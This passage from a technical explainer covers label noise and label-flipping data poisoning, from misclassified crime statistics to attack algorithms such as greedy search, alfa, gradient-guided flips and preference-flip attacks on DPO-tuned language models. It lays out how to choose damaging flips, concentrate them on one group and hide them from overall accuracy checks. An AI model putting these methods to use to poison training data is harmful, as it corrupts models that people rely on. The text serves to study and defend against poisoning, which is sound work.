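The city's own investigation points more towards confusion. The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission reviewed a sample of 3,856 reports of lesser crimes and agreed that a significant number were aggravated assaults. In the San Fernando Sun's *Many Aggravated Assault Crimes in L.A. Misclassified* (2015), the inspector general said that an "overwhelming majority" of the staff who classified crimes did not understand the process. The FBI's categories did not always match the penal codes that officers use for charges, and the department got further inconsistencies when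 it asked the FBI for help.

Both explanations may be right, since an officer who is unsure of the rule but knows what his captain wants will tend to choose the less serious category. One-sided errors are only weak evidence of bad intent, because staff who treat "simple assault" as the default will make them in good faith.

For a model that predicts serious assaults, where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. If staff in every district record 14% of serious assaults as minor, the ranking of the districts stays the same. But suppose two districts each have 100 serious assaults, and one captain's staff record 40 of them as minor while the other's record only 5. The data then show 60 serious assaults in the first district and 95 in the second, and a system that sends patrols to the most violent places will send too few to the first. This example is hypothetical, and none of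 these accounts of Los Angeles shows that the misclassified assaults reached a predictive system.

Medical billing usually rewards more serious labels. The US Medicare programme pays private insurers more for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimated that patients in these private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same patients would have had in traditional Medicare. Some of the extra diagnoses are real, since an insurer that gains from complete records may also note conditions that other doctors leave out. A developer who trains a model on billing codes therefore can't assume that the plan with fewer diagnoses has the better labels.

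### Honest mistakes

Honest errors can also follow a pattern. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans, often with images from public collections. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 of these studies in detail in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use. One of their concerns was that anyone could contribute images to some of the collections, so developers could not know whether the patients had COVID-19.

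A collection of medical images from many contributors is an unsecured source even if every contributor means well. Its label errors are also unlikely to be evenly spread. If one hospital diagnosed patients by their symptoms because it did not yet have enough tests, its wrong labels would all be on images from the same scanners. A model can learn to recognise a scanner, so it could learn to associate those scanners with the wrong labels.

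The review also describes a problem that checking labels would not solve. Some developers used scans of children aged one to five as their examples of patients without COVID-19. Even if the labels were correct, a model might learn to tell children from adults instead of detecting COVID-19.

Even simple labelling tasks produce many errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) paid people to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. Three people labelled each picture. A single person's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and taking the majority label reduced this to 9%. These figures assume that the collection's original labels are correct, although even test labels can contain errors.

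Wei and colleagues found that the errors depended on the individual picture. We would expect this, since a cat is easier to mistake for a dog in a blurred picture than in a sharp one. Paying another annotator helps less with such pictures, because the next person is likely to make the same mistake.

### Learning from randomly wrong labels

Uniform noise is the easiest pattern to analyse. Suppose a learner has a finite list of possible rules, one of which is correct. With clean labels, it can discard every rule that contradicts an example. But a single wrong label can make it discard the correct rule, so Angluin and Laird let the learner choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

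Suppose labels flip independently with probability $r$, and a rule gives the wrong answer in a share $d$ of cases. The rule disagrees with the recorded label in two situations: when the rule is wrong and the label is right, and when the rule is right and the label is wrong. Together these have probability

$$d(1-r)+(1-d)\,r \;=\; r+d\,(1-2r)$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$, so it disagrees with a share $r$ of the labels. If $r$ is below one half, every other rule disagrees with a larger share. With enough data, the learner will therefore find the correct rule or one very close to it, even if 40% of the labels are wrong.

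It needs more data, however, because noise narrows the gap between good and bad rules. With clean labels, a rule that is wrong in 10% of cases disagrees with 10% of the labels and the correct rule with none. At a flip rate of 20%, the figures are 26% and 20%, so the gap is 6 points. At 40%, they are 42% and 40%, and the gap is only 2 points. The sample needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so uniform noise multiplies the data requirement by

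$$\frac{1}{(1-2r)^2}$$

This is about 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. At 50%, the labels are random, so no amount of data is enough.

The factor describes how much data is sufficient in theory and does not predict how much a particular neural network will need. It also leaves out computing time. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable even for simple kinds of rules, though they give an efficient method for one important class.

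The result also depends on the errors being independent and equally likely everywhere. Angluin and Laird give an example in which the correct label is always "yes". One kind of case makes up 10% of the data, and 60% of its labels are wrong. The other kind makes up 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is below one half. The correct rule, "yes" for every case, disagrees with that 49.2%. A rule that gives "no" for the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so the learner chooses it, and more data makes this wrong choice more likely.

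The learner would choose the wrong rule even without the very high noise among the common cases. If their labels were all correct, the overall flip rate would be 6%, so the correct rule would disagree with 6% of the labels and the wrong rule with 4%.

### What an adversary can force

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, with a full version in 1993), consider a much stronger opponent. For each example, there is a probability $r$ that he may replace both the example and its label with anything he likes. He knows the correct rule and the current state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $e$ unless

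$$r<\frac{e}{1+e}$$

Learning to within 10% error is possible only if fewer than about 9.1% of the training examples are malicious, regardless of the amount of data or computing power.

A simplified version of their proof uses 1,100 records, of which 1,000 are genuine. Among the genuine records are 100 of a rare kind whose correct label is "yes". The opponent supplies the other 100 records, 9.1% of the total, which are copies of the rare kind labelled "no". The learner now has 100 rare records with each label. The file would be the same if the correct label were "no" and the opponent had added the copies labelled "yes", so the learner can only guess which label is correct. A wrong guess means an error on 10% of genuine cases.

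Kearns and Li chose this model partly to cover accidents, such as hardware faults that corrupt data unpredictably and transmission equipment that fails in bursts. If a developer knows nothing about the pattern of the errors, a guarantee has to cover the worst pattern, whether or not anyone intended it.

A label-flipping attacker cannot alter the examples, but one who sees the whole file and chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than the opponent in Kearns and Li's model, whose opportunities come at random. Suppose 200 of 1,000 records are of one kind and should be labeled "yes". The attacker flips 100 of them, so the labels are evenly split and the learner has to guess. A wrong guess affects 20% of cases, twice the flip rate. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives twice the flip rate as the best error that any learner can guarantee against a labels-only attacker,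 if its model always returns the same answer for the same input.

Blanc shows that allowing a model to answer at random can halve this figure. In the example, it would answer "yes" to about half of the 200 cases and be wrong on 100. Deciding on social benefits by coin flip would be hard to defend, but Blanc notes that a randomised answer is equivalent to reporting a probability. If the model reports 50% for these cases, the office has a reason to send them to a caseworker.

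The limits for models that do not randomise compare as follows:

| Share of wrong examples | Uniform label noise: data needed | Malicious examples at random positions: lowest error a learner can guarantee | Label flips that the attacker chooses: lowest error a learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 times as much | 2.0% | 4% |
| 10% | 1.6 times as much | 11.1% | 20% |
| 20% | 2.8 times as much | 25% | 40% |

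Xiao and colleagues, citing Kearns and Li, give $r/(1-r)$ as the lowest possible error under "stochastic" label noise. This is the formula above, rearranged, but Kearns and Li prove it for malicious errors. Under uniform label noise below 50%, more data can reduce the error towards zero.

Systems that learn from only one label, such as a fraud detector trained only on cases marked as fraud, are an exception. Kearns and Li show that for almost any set of rules, the same limit, $e/(1+e)$, then applies to random misclassification, at least if the learner does not know the exact noise rate. The learner cannot tell a mislabelled example from an unusual genuine one because it has no examples with the other label, which would partly reveal the errors.

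### Two hundred flips in 10,000 records

If 200 of 10,000 records have flipped labels and the flips fall at random, about 98% of the labels in every large group are correct. A group of 300 will contain six wrong labels on average, and fewer than one such group in a thousand will contain more than 15.

Now suppose all 200 flips fall in one group of 300 people who all deserve "yes". The group now has 200 "no" labels and 100 "yes" labels, so a model that can recognise the group will learn to answer "no". It will be wrong about all 300 people, but its overall accuracy can still be 97%.

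This model scores even higher against the recorded labels, at 99%, because it disagrees with only the 100 correct labels in the group. A model that is right about everyone scores only 98%, because it disagrees with the 200 flipped labels. If the validation data contain the same errors, a developer who selects the version with the highest score will reject the correct model.

The attacker did not need all 200 flips, as 151 would have reversed the majority. With 200, he could have reversed the majority in a group of 399, which is just under the 4% in the table. If the attendance system's training set has 20 photographs of each of 500 employees, it also contains 10,000 examples. An attacker could reverse the majority for one employee with even fewer flips, by putting a colleague's name on 11 of that employee's photographs, a flip rate of 0.11%.

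Concentrating flips on one group works only if the model can tell that group apart. If the 300 people look just like thousands of others in the data, the correct labels of the others outweigh their wrong ones. A very simple model may also be unable to treat a small group separately. This protects the group from concentrated flips, but the same model will also ignore the group's labels when they are correct and differ from everyone else's.

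Label errors do most of their harm when they are concentrated in one group of records, so an attacker has a strong reason to concentrate them. Accidental errors can be concentrated too, and they harm the people affected just as much. For example, a company may send all the records from one region to a contractor who has misunderstood the instructions. Or an engineer moving data to a new system may map an old category to the wrong new one, which flips the label of every record in that category.

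An average flip rate doesn't show whether the wrong labels are spread across the data or concentrated in one group. If about 2% of labels are flipped, a developer who checks a random sample of 100 records will find about two errors either way. The sample will include only about three people from the affected group, so the errors are easy to dismiss as noise.

### Deep networks and uniform noise

Research once seemed to suggest that wrong labels had little effect on deep neural networks. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples added for every clean one. The networks still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

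If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about ten of every 100 are correct by chance. Adding the clean example gives the correct digit about 11 labels out of 101, while each wrong digit has about ten. The correct label is therefore the most common by a small margin, which a network can detect with enough data. Rolnick and colleagues found that training with this much noise requires a significantly larger dataset.

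They also report good results when the wrong labels favoured classes that are easy to confuse, so tolerance is not limited to perfectly uniform noise. But even with that bias, the correct label can still be the most common one. In the group of 300, the correct label is no longer the most common.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later gave a proof for uniform noise, which they call symmetric. With $K$ classes, certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided that the flip rate is below

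$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The limit for symmetric noise is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The flip rate in the MNIST experiment was about 89%, just below the ten-class limit. Priebe and colleagues conclude that such networks need no special protection against symmetric noise up to this limit. They do not extend that conclusion to other noise patterns, for which they expect methods that use the noisy data to do better than methods that leave it out.

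The people who labelled CIFAR-10 for Wei and colleagues did not make symmetric errors. Wei and colleagues found that training methods had more trouble with these human errors than with artificial ones that depended only on the class. A single annotator's flip rate was 18%, far below the 90% limit for symmetric errors, but that limit does not apply to errors that cluster on particular pictures.

Label flips chosen to cause damage are much more harmful than random ones. Xiao and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in several real datasets and trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on 500 examples at a time. When they chose the flips to cause as much damage as possible, the error rate reached almost 50%, about as bad as guessing between two labels. Random flips barely raised it to 30%. A developer who tests a system by flipping labels at random will therefore get a reassuring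 result but learn little about how the system would cope with an attacker, or with a contractor who misunderstood the instructions for one group.

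## How an attacker chooses which labels to flip

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the model's overall error rate, no matter which cases it gets wrong. If he can flip only a limited number of labels, he needs to find the flips that would do the most damage. The labels alone don't show this, so he has to work out what model the developer would train on the altered data and how often it would be wrong.

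### A problem with two levels

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer responds by training a model. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, give the version for label flips. In slightly different notation, with labels coded as −1 and +1, the attacker solves

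$$\max_{u}\ \frac{1}{v}\sum_{j=1}^{v}\ell\big(f_{\theta(u)}(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\le p$$

$$\text{where}\qquad \theta(u)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The list $u$ has one entry for each of the $n$ training examples: 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 otherwise. The attacker may flip at most $p$ labels. The label in the file after the attack, $\tilde y_i$, is $-y_i$ for a flipped example and $y_i$ for any other. The second formula is the developer's ordinary training, which produces the parameters $\theta(u)$. The first formula measures the damage as the trained model's average loss on $v$ clean examples $(x'_j, y'_j)$ that the attacker keeps for this purpose.

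To measure the exact effect of a set of flips, the attacker has to train a model on the data with those labels flipped. With 100 training examples and 20 flips, there are about $5\times10^{20}$ possible sets, and a computer that trained a million models per second would need 17 million years to try them all. Xiao and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for support vector machines, which means that nobody knows a fast method that solves every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

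Some narrower problems are easy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers a case in which each training label adds a fixed amount to the model's score for a given input. An attacker who wants to change one prediction can rank the training labels by how much flipping each one would narrow the gap between the winning label and its rival, then flip from the top until the gap closes. This gives the smallest possible set of flips. In general, though, the effect of one flip depends on the others, so attackers must use approximate methods.

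### Random flips

The simplest method is to flip labels at random, which requires no knowledge of the model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tried it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained three types of classifier on 8,000 images from each collection, replaced some labels with random wrong ones, and tested on 2,000 images with clean labels. The accuracies, in percent, were:

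| Images | Model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Clothing | Linear support vector machine | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
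| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

On the digits, flipping 20% of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7.05 percentage points and the random forest's by only 0.75, or 15 test images. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed throughout, so differences as small as the forest's may be due to chance, but the gap between the forest and the two linear models is too large for that.

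The models differ because a single label affects more of the predictions in some models than in others. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine give each pixel one weight per class and add up the results. A wrong label changes weights that the model uses for every image, and it changes them most when it contradicts an otherwise confident prediction. These models also have up to 7,850 weights, nearly as many as there are training images, which makes it easier for them to fit individual wrong labels.

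A random forest combines many decision trees, here 100, each of which sorts images using a series of yes-or-no questions about their pixels. A wrong label mainly affects how a tree classifies the small group of similar images it sorts together with the mislabeled one. Each tree also usually trains on a random resample of the data that leaves out about a third of the examples. Different trees therefore make different mistakes, which are outvoted when the forest takes the majority vote.

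Khan and Abusaqer warn against concluding that forests resist poisoning in general. The vote helps only while the trees disagree about the wrong labels. If an attacker flips most labels in one region, nearly every tree will learn the same mistake.

Large neural networks also lose little accuracy when the flips are not chosen carefully. Lu and colleagues added 3% mislabelled images to the full MNIST collection, using a fixed rule that turns 1 into 9, 2 into 8, and so on, regardless of which images would do the most damage. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for logistic regression, 0.05 for a three-layer neural network and 0.01 for a convolutional network, a type designed for images. On CIFAR-10, a larger network called ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points.

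### Greedy search

The algorithm of Paudice and colleagues chooses the flips one at a time. For each label, it flips the label, retrains the model and measures the damage on clean validation data. It keeps the flip that does the most damage, then repeats the process with the remaining labels until it has made $p$ flips.

We can work through one step by hand with the ten emails from the first section and the least-squares classifier. Suppose the attacker also has ten clean validation emails at the same positions and measures damage as the average squared distance between the line and the correct labels.

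If he flips the email at 1, the training set has six labels of +1 and four of −1, so their average is 0.2. The slope of the fitted line falls from $25/82.5$ to $16/82.5$, or about 0.194. The line is now $0.2+0.194\,(x-5.5)$, which crosses zero at 4.47. Repeating this for the other legitimate emails gives:

| Email flipped | Boundary | Average loss on the clean emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 0.242 |
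| 1 | 4.47 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 4.58 | 0.342 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 0.293 |
| 5 | 4.81 | 0.284 |

Flipping the spam emails gives the same losses in reverse order, so the email at 10 ties with the email at 1. The algorithm picks one of them, say the email at 1. Each of the five flips in the table causes one mistake on the validation emails, at position 5, so an attacker who only counted mistakes could not have told the flips apart.

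The second step shows why the algorithm retrains after every flip. Flipping the label of the email at 1 or the email at 10 does the most damage of any single flip, but flipping both returns the boundary to 5.5, where the filter makes no mistakes. Flipping 1 and 2 instead moves the boundary to 1.83, and the filter discards four of the five legitimate emails. The average loss is 0.713, compared with 0.635 for flipping 1 and 10, so the greedy algorithm chooses 1 and 2. In this small example, that is the most damaging of all 45 possible pairs.

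Greedy search can miss flips that do damage only in combination. In the attendance system, an attacker needed to put the wrong name on 11 of 20 photographs of one employee, and the first few flips might cause no errors. Measuring loss instead of counting errors helps, because loss can rise before any prediction changes.

To choose 20 labels to flip among 100 examples, the algorithm trains 1,810 models, which an ordinary computer can manage. To choose 3% of the labels on the 60,000 training images in MNIST, it would have to train more than 100 million.

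Paudice and colleagues tested their attack on a linear classifier in three tasks: diagnosing breast cancer, telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, and detecting spam. They repeated each test on ten random splits of the data, with 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. When the attack flipped 20% of the training labels, the average error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 for breast cancer, 6.0 for digits and 4.5 for spam.

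These factors probably overstate the danger to a system trained on much more data. Each digit has 784 pixels, so the classifier had far more weights than training examples and could fit almost any set of labels. Also, a small rise in errors produces a large factor when the clean error rate is low, as it usually is for telling 1 from 7. Lu and colleagues found that two other poisoning attacks on the same pair of digits became less effective as the training set grew, even though the share of poisoned examples stayed at 3%. Those attacks also alter the images, so the finding may not apply exactly to label flips.

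The flipped labels in the email example belong to the points farthest from the boundary, and Paudice and colleagues expect aggressive attackers to favour such points. Flips there are easier to spot, and their proposed defence relies on this.

### Alternating between the model and the flips

Xiao and colleagues avoid retraining for every candidate set of labels with a method called alfa ("adversarial label flip attack"). It searches for labels that a support vector machine trained on them fits well, but one trained on the clean labels fits badly. Training on such labels moves the model's predictions away from the correct labels, while the developer still sees a good fit to the recorded data.

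A support vector machine gives each example a score $f(x)$, whose sign is the predicted label. Its loss is $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, so it penalises wrong predictions and also correct ones that are too close to the boundary. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Train a support vector machine $f_0$ on the clean labels, and record its loss on each example with the correct label and with the flipped one.
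2. Choose the $p$ examples with the highest flip scores, given below.
3. Train a new machine $f$ on the labels that result.
4. Recompute the scores with $f$, choose again, and repeat until the choice settles.

The score of example $i$ is

$$s_i=\big[\ell(f_0(x_i),-y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),-y_i)\big]-\big[\ell(f_0(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much better the new machine fits the wrong label than the clean machine does, and the second measures the same difference for the right label. In the published version, an example can be partly flipped during the search, for instance 30% one label and 70% the other, which turns the choice of flips into a problem that standard software solves quickly. At the end, the attack flips the $p$ labels with the largest flipped shares.

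In the first round, the new machine has not been trained yet, so the algorithm sets that machine's losses to zero. An example that $f_0$ classifies correctly with a score of 2 has a loss of 0 with the right label and 3 with the wrong one, so $s_i=3$. For an example with a score of only 0.1, the losses are 0.9 and 1.1, so $s_i=0.2$. The attack therefore starts with the examples that $f_0$ classifies correctly with the highest scores. Later rounds drop flips that the new machine cannot fit, for example because the surrounding examples still have their correct labels. They keep flips that make one another easier to fit.

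Xiao and colleagues also developed three related attacks. The first treats labels as continuous numbers and adjusts them gradually to raise the error. The second tries many candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that tilts the decision boundary most. The third builds clusters of flips that work well together, which takes much more computing time but often does the most damage.

On real data with 20% of labels flipped, the four optimised attacks were far more effective than three simple rules: flipping labels at random, flipping the examples nearest the decision boundary, or flipping those farthest from it. In a smaller test with 200 artificial training points and a curved boundary, 20 flips raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

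Simply flipping the farthest examples worked fairly well against linear support vector machines, but not against ones that can produce curved boundaries. A linear boundary has to move or tilt as a whole, so the farther away a flipped example is, the more it can shift the boundary. A curved boundary can bend around a few distant flips and stay in place elsewhere. But an attacker who chooses flips well can exploit this flexibility by bending the boundary where many genuine examples lie. Xiao and colleagues therefore caution that a more flexible model may be less secure.

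### Steering each step of training

Large models learn in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi choose flips that turn the gradient away from the direction it would have without them.

In logistic regression with two labels, if the model gives the recorded label a score of $s$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. Flipping the label changes the loss to $\ln(1+e^{s})$, which adds $s$ to it. Since $s$ is a weighted sum of the features, the flip shifts the gradient by an amount that depends only on the features and the label. The shifts from several flips add up, so the attacker can rank the flips without retraining the model.

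With more than two labels, the value of flipping example $n$ is

$$\Gamma_n=\max_c\,\langle\Delta_c,x_n\rangle-\langle\Delta_{y_n},x_n\rangle$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the part of the honest gradient that belongs to label $c$, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If $\langle\Delta_c,x_n\rangle$ is large, honest training is about to make label $c$ less likely for this example. The attack therefore assigns the label whose likelihood honest training is about to reduce most. It flips the examples with the largest positive $\Gamma_n$, up to the limit.

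El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this choice is the best way to oppose the honest gradient in a single step if the server averages everyone's contributions. It may not be the best over a whole training run, because a flip that does less harm now could make more harm possible later.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged over six runs, these flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. The damage was measurable even with only 5% of the labels changed. The rule also worked against a small neural network, and against servers that replace the average with a median or discard the most extreme 10% of values at each end. Against such servers, changing labels alone did almost as much damage as an established attack in which malicious participants send the server false parameter changes of their own design.

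In these experiments, the attacker can choose new flips in every round. A participant in federated learning could do this because the labels stay on its own computer, but a contractor who delivers a labelled file once could not.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to language models tuned with DPO, where each label records which of two answers is better. In the setting it analyses, swapping the two answers again shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The attacker picks the model he wants and looks for a set of flips $F$ that satisfies

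$$\sum_{i\in F}\Delta g_i=-g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the chosen model and $\Delta g_i$ is the shift from flip $i$. The total gradient at that point is then zero. Because the loss has only one minimum in this setting, training ends at the attacker's model. An exact solution may not exist, so the attacker may have to accept a set of flips that brings the gradient close to zero. He still has to search through many combinations, but he can check each one by addition.

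### Flipped labels in context examples

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its maker has trained in advance to work with tables of data. A company using one supplies labelled rows, called the context, along with the new rows it wants labelled. The model predicts the missing labels from the context without further training, so its parameters do not change.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on recognising malicious network traffic. Each context had 2,000 rows, half of them malicious, and the simulated attacker relabelled some malicious rows as benign. On one dataset, both models still classified more than 99% of test rows correctly with 10% of labels flipped. With 20% flipped, accuracy fell to 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL. On a second dataset, of traffic from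 internet-connected devices, accuracy with 20% flipped was 99.6% for TabPFN-2.5 and 86.9% for TabICL.

If the 20% is a share of all 2,000 rows, as in the paper's backdoor experiment, 400 of the 1,000 malicious rows were mislabeled and the other 600, still a majority, were labeled correctly. A classifier that learned these proportions exactly would label traffic malicious only if its true chance of being malicious was above 83%. Most of the traffic in these datasets is easy to classify, which may explain why TabPFN-2.5's performance fell so little. The same flips could do more damage on a task with more ambiguous cases.

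TabICL's results varied considerably over the five trials, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points on the first dataset. XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees, kept an accuracy of 99.8%, but Nassiri and colleagues trained it on clean labels as a control. The comparison is therefore little help in judging which type of model is safer.

A flipped label in the context affects the next prediction, so if a company refreshes its context every day, an attack takes effect within a day. The damage is also easier to undo, because it stops as soon as someone corrects or removes the row. A wrong label misleads the model in much the same way in a context as in a training set, so providers should apply the same checks to both, even though AESIA's glossary entry strictly covers only labels in the training set.

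### Attackers who know less

The optimised attacks assume a very well-informed attacker:

| Method | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Access to some labels |
| Farthest examples first | The examples, and a sense of which cases are clear |
| Greedy search | The training data, the learning algorithm and clean validation data |
| alfa | The training data and the settings of the support vector machine |
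| Gradient-guided flips | The model's parameters and the honest gradient in every round |

Paudice and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic in practice but defend them as a way to study the worst case. Xiao and colleagues leave the study of attackers with limited knowledge to future work.

An attacker with one email account and no view of the filter might label 50 of the 100,000 messages on which the provider retrains it, or 0.05%. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, flipping 5% of the labels at random, a hundred times that share, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.4 points. Even if he chose the best labels to flip, he would be unlikely to lower the filter's overall accuracy noticeably, so he would have more to gain from targeting one sender or one kind of message.

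The attacker can still choose better than at random. Anyone can recognise blatant spam, and reporting it as legitimate approximates flipping the examples farthest from the decision boundary, which works fairly well against linear models. He can also estimate where the boundary lies by sending test messages to his own account and seeing which ones land in the junk folder.

A contractor that labels most of the data is much closer to the attacker in these studies. It has the examples and the correct labels, and it can set some aside for validation. It may not know which type of model the developer will train, but it can train a surrogate model to stand in for the developer's, then choose the flips that damage the surrogate most.

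There is little evidence on whether such flips would also damage the developer's model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest the surrogate approach for attackers who cannot see the model's parameters, and expect it to be less effective, but they did not test it. Their rule, derived for logistic regression, also worked against a small neural network, but the attacker could see the network's parameters in every round. The result therefore does not show that flips chosen without that access would work.

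One result suggests that flips chosen to damage one type of model do not always work as well on another. Flipping the farthest examples hurt linear support vector machines much more than those with curved decision boundaries, so a contractor that guessed the wrong type of model could waste many of its flips. It could reduce this risk by training several surrogate models of different types and choosing flips that damage all of them.

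Nassiri and colleagues built surrogates for a different attack, which alters the rows to be classified instead of the labels. They trained the surrogates on the probabilities that the target models returned, and the surrogates agreed with those models on about 98% to 99% of clean rows. This is weak evidence that the surrogates were faithful copies, because all the models were right on nearly every row, and two accurate models will agree most of the time even if they make different mistakes.

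The developer has everything these attacks require, including the final model, and can run them on a copy of its own training data to find out how much damage a given number of well-chosen flips could do.

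## Attacks on one class, one group or one trigger

A targeted attack aims to cause errors on one class, group, person or kind of input and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. It needs few flips because the wrong labels only have to outweigh the correct labels of the cases under attack, as in the earlier example of 200 flips among 10,000 records.

### How far overall accuracy can fall

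Let $b$ be the attacked class's share of the test data, and let $R$ be the model's recall for that class, meaning the share of its members that the model recognises. If $A_{\text{rest}}$ is the accuracy on everything else, the overall accuracy is

$$A=(1-b)\,A_{\text{rest}}+b\,R$$

Suppose the attack lowers the recall to $R'$ and changes nothing else. The first term then cancels out:

$$A-A'=b\,(R-R')\;\le\; b$$

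An attack that affects only one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the test data. If the class makes up 3% of the data and its recall drops from 90% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only $0.03\times0.9$, or 2.7 percentage points, even though the model no longer recognises the class at all.

A developer who tests an old and a new version on the same data would probably notice a loss of 2.7 points. But if the first version was already trained on flipped labels, the developer has no clean figure to compare it with and may conclude that the task is hard. With smaller classes, the loss is smaller than the test's margin of error. For an accuracy of 95%, a test with 1,000 examples has a margin of about 1.4 points either way, while errors on a class that makes up 0.2% of the examples can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

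The limit applies only to average accuracy. If the model in the example has ten classes, the average of the ten recalls falls by 9 points, and the recall of the attacked class falls by 90 points. If the test labels are correct, testers can therefore use per-class recall to detect an attack that they could miss by checking only average accuracy on the same data.

The limit also assumes that accuracy on the other classes stays the same. If it falls too, overall accuracy can drop by more than $b$. It can also rise, which makes the attack even harder to detect from overall accuracy.

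### A doubtful result on truck sounds

Dahme derives the same limit and illustrates it with the vehicle recordings from Melbourne. About 84% of the 9,600 recordings are of cars and 2.7% are of trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three training runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Dahme emphasises that those 48 flips are 0.5% of the dataset, but they changed about 26% of the truck labels, because the training set contained only about 182 trucks. Dahme acknowledges that the small number of trucks partly explains the result. It doesn't fully explain it, because the other 74% of the truck labels were still correct, and a network that could recognise trucks would be expected to keep classifying them as trucks.

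The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. If the clean network recognised nearly all trucks and the poisoned one nearly none, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points, unless other classes improved by the same amount. It didn't fall. The clean network may already have been bad at recognising trucks. A program that always answered "car" would be right 84.4% of the time, and the clean network was only 3.2 points more accurate.

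Dahme reports that the clean network classified approximately 0% of trucks as cars, but gives no counts or table of errors to support this. Even if the figure is right, the clean network may have misclassified the trucks as buses. That would be just as wrong as classifying them as cars, so the attack would leave the accuracy unchanged.

The condition with a 2% flip rate has a more obvious mistake. It lists 192 relabelled trucks, about ten more than the training set contained.

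In a second experiment, Dahme also added a small bright square to the altered recordings' spectrograms (pictures of their sound) as a backdoor trigger. The network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the square. Dahme concludes that a trigger becomes redundant when the class is rare. But any network that classifies nearly every truck as a car, for whatever reason, would give this result. The test was also small, since the percentage matches 37 trucks out of 39, or 74 out of 78.

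None of this affects the limit on accuracy, which follows from simple arithmetic. The claim that 48 flipped labels are enough to stop a network from recognising trucks needs a replication that also reports how well the network recognised them when trained on clean data.

### One class in federated learning

Better evidence comes from federated learning. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided the CIFAR-10 images at random among 50 simulated participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server averaged the models of five participants. The malicious participants relabelled all their dog images as cats but otherwise followed the protocol.

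This attack requires much less knowledge than that of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, who chose new flips in every round with the help of the model's parameters. A malicious participant here needs to know only which class to relabel. Dogs make up a tenth of the pictures, so the share of all labels that the attack flipped is a tenth of the share of malicious participants:

| Malicious participants | Share of all labels flipped | Fall in recall for dogs (percentage points) |
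|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 2% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 3% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 4% | 69.2 |

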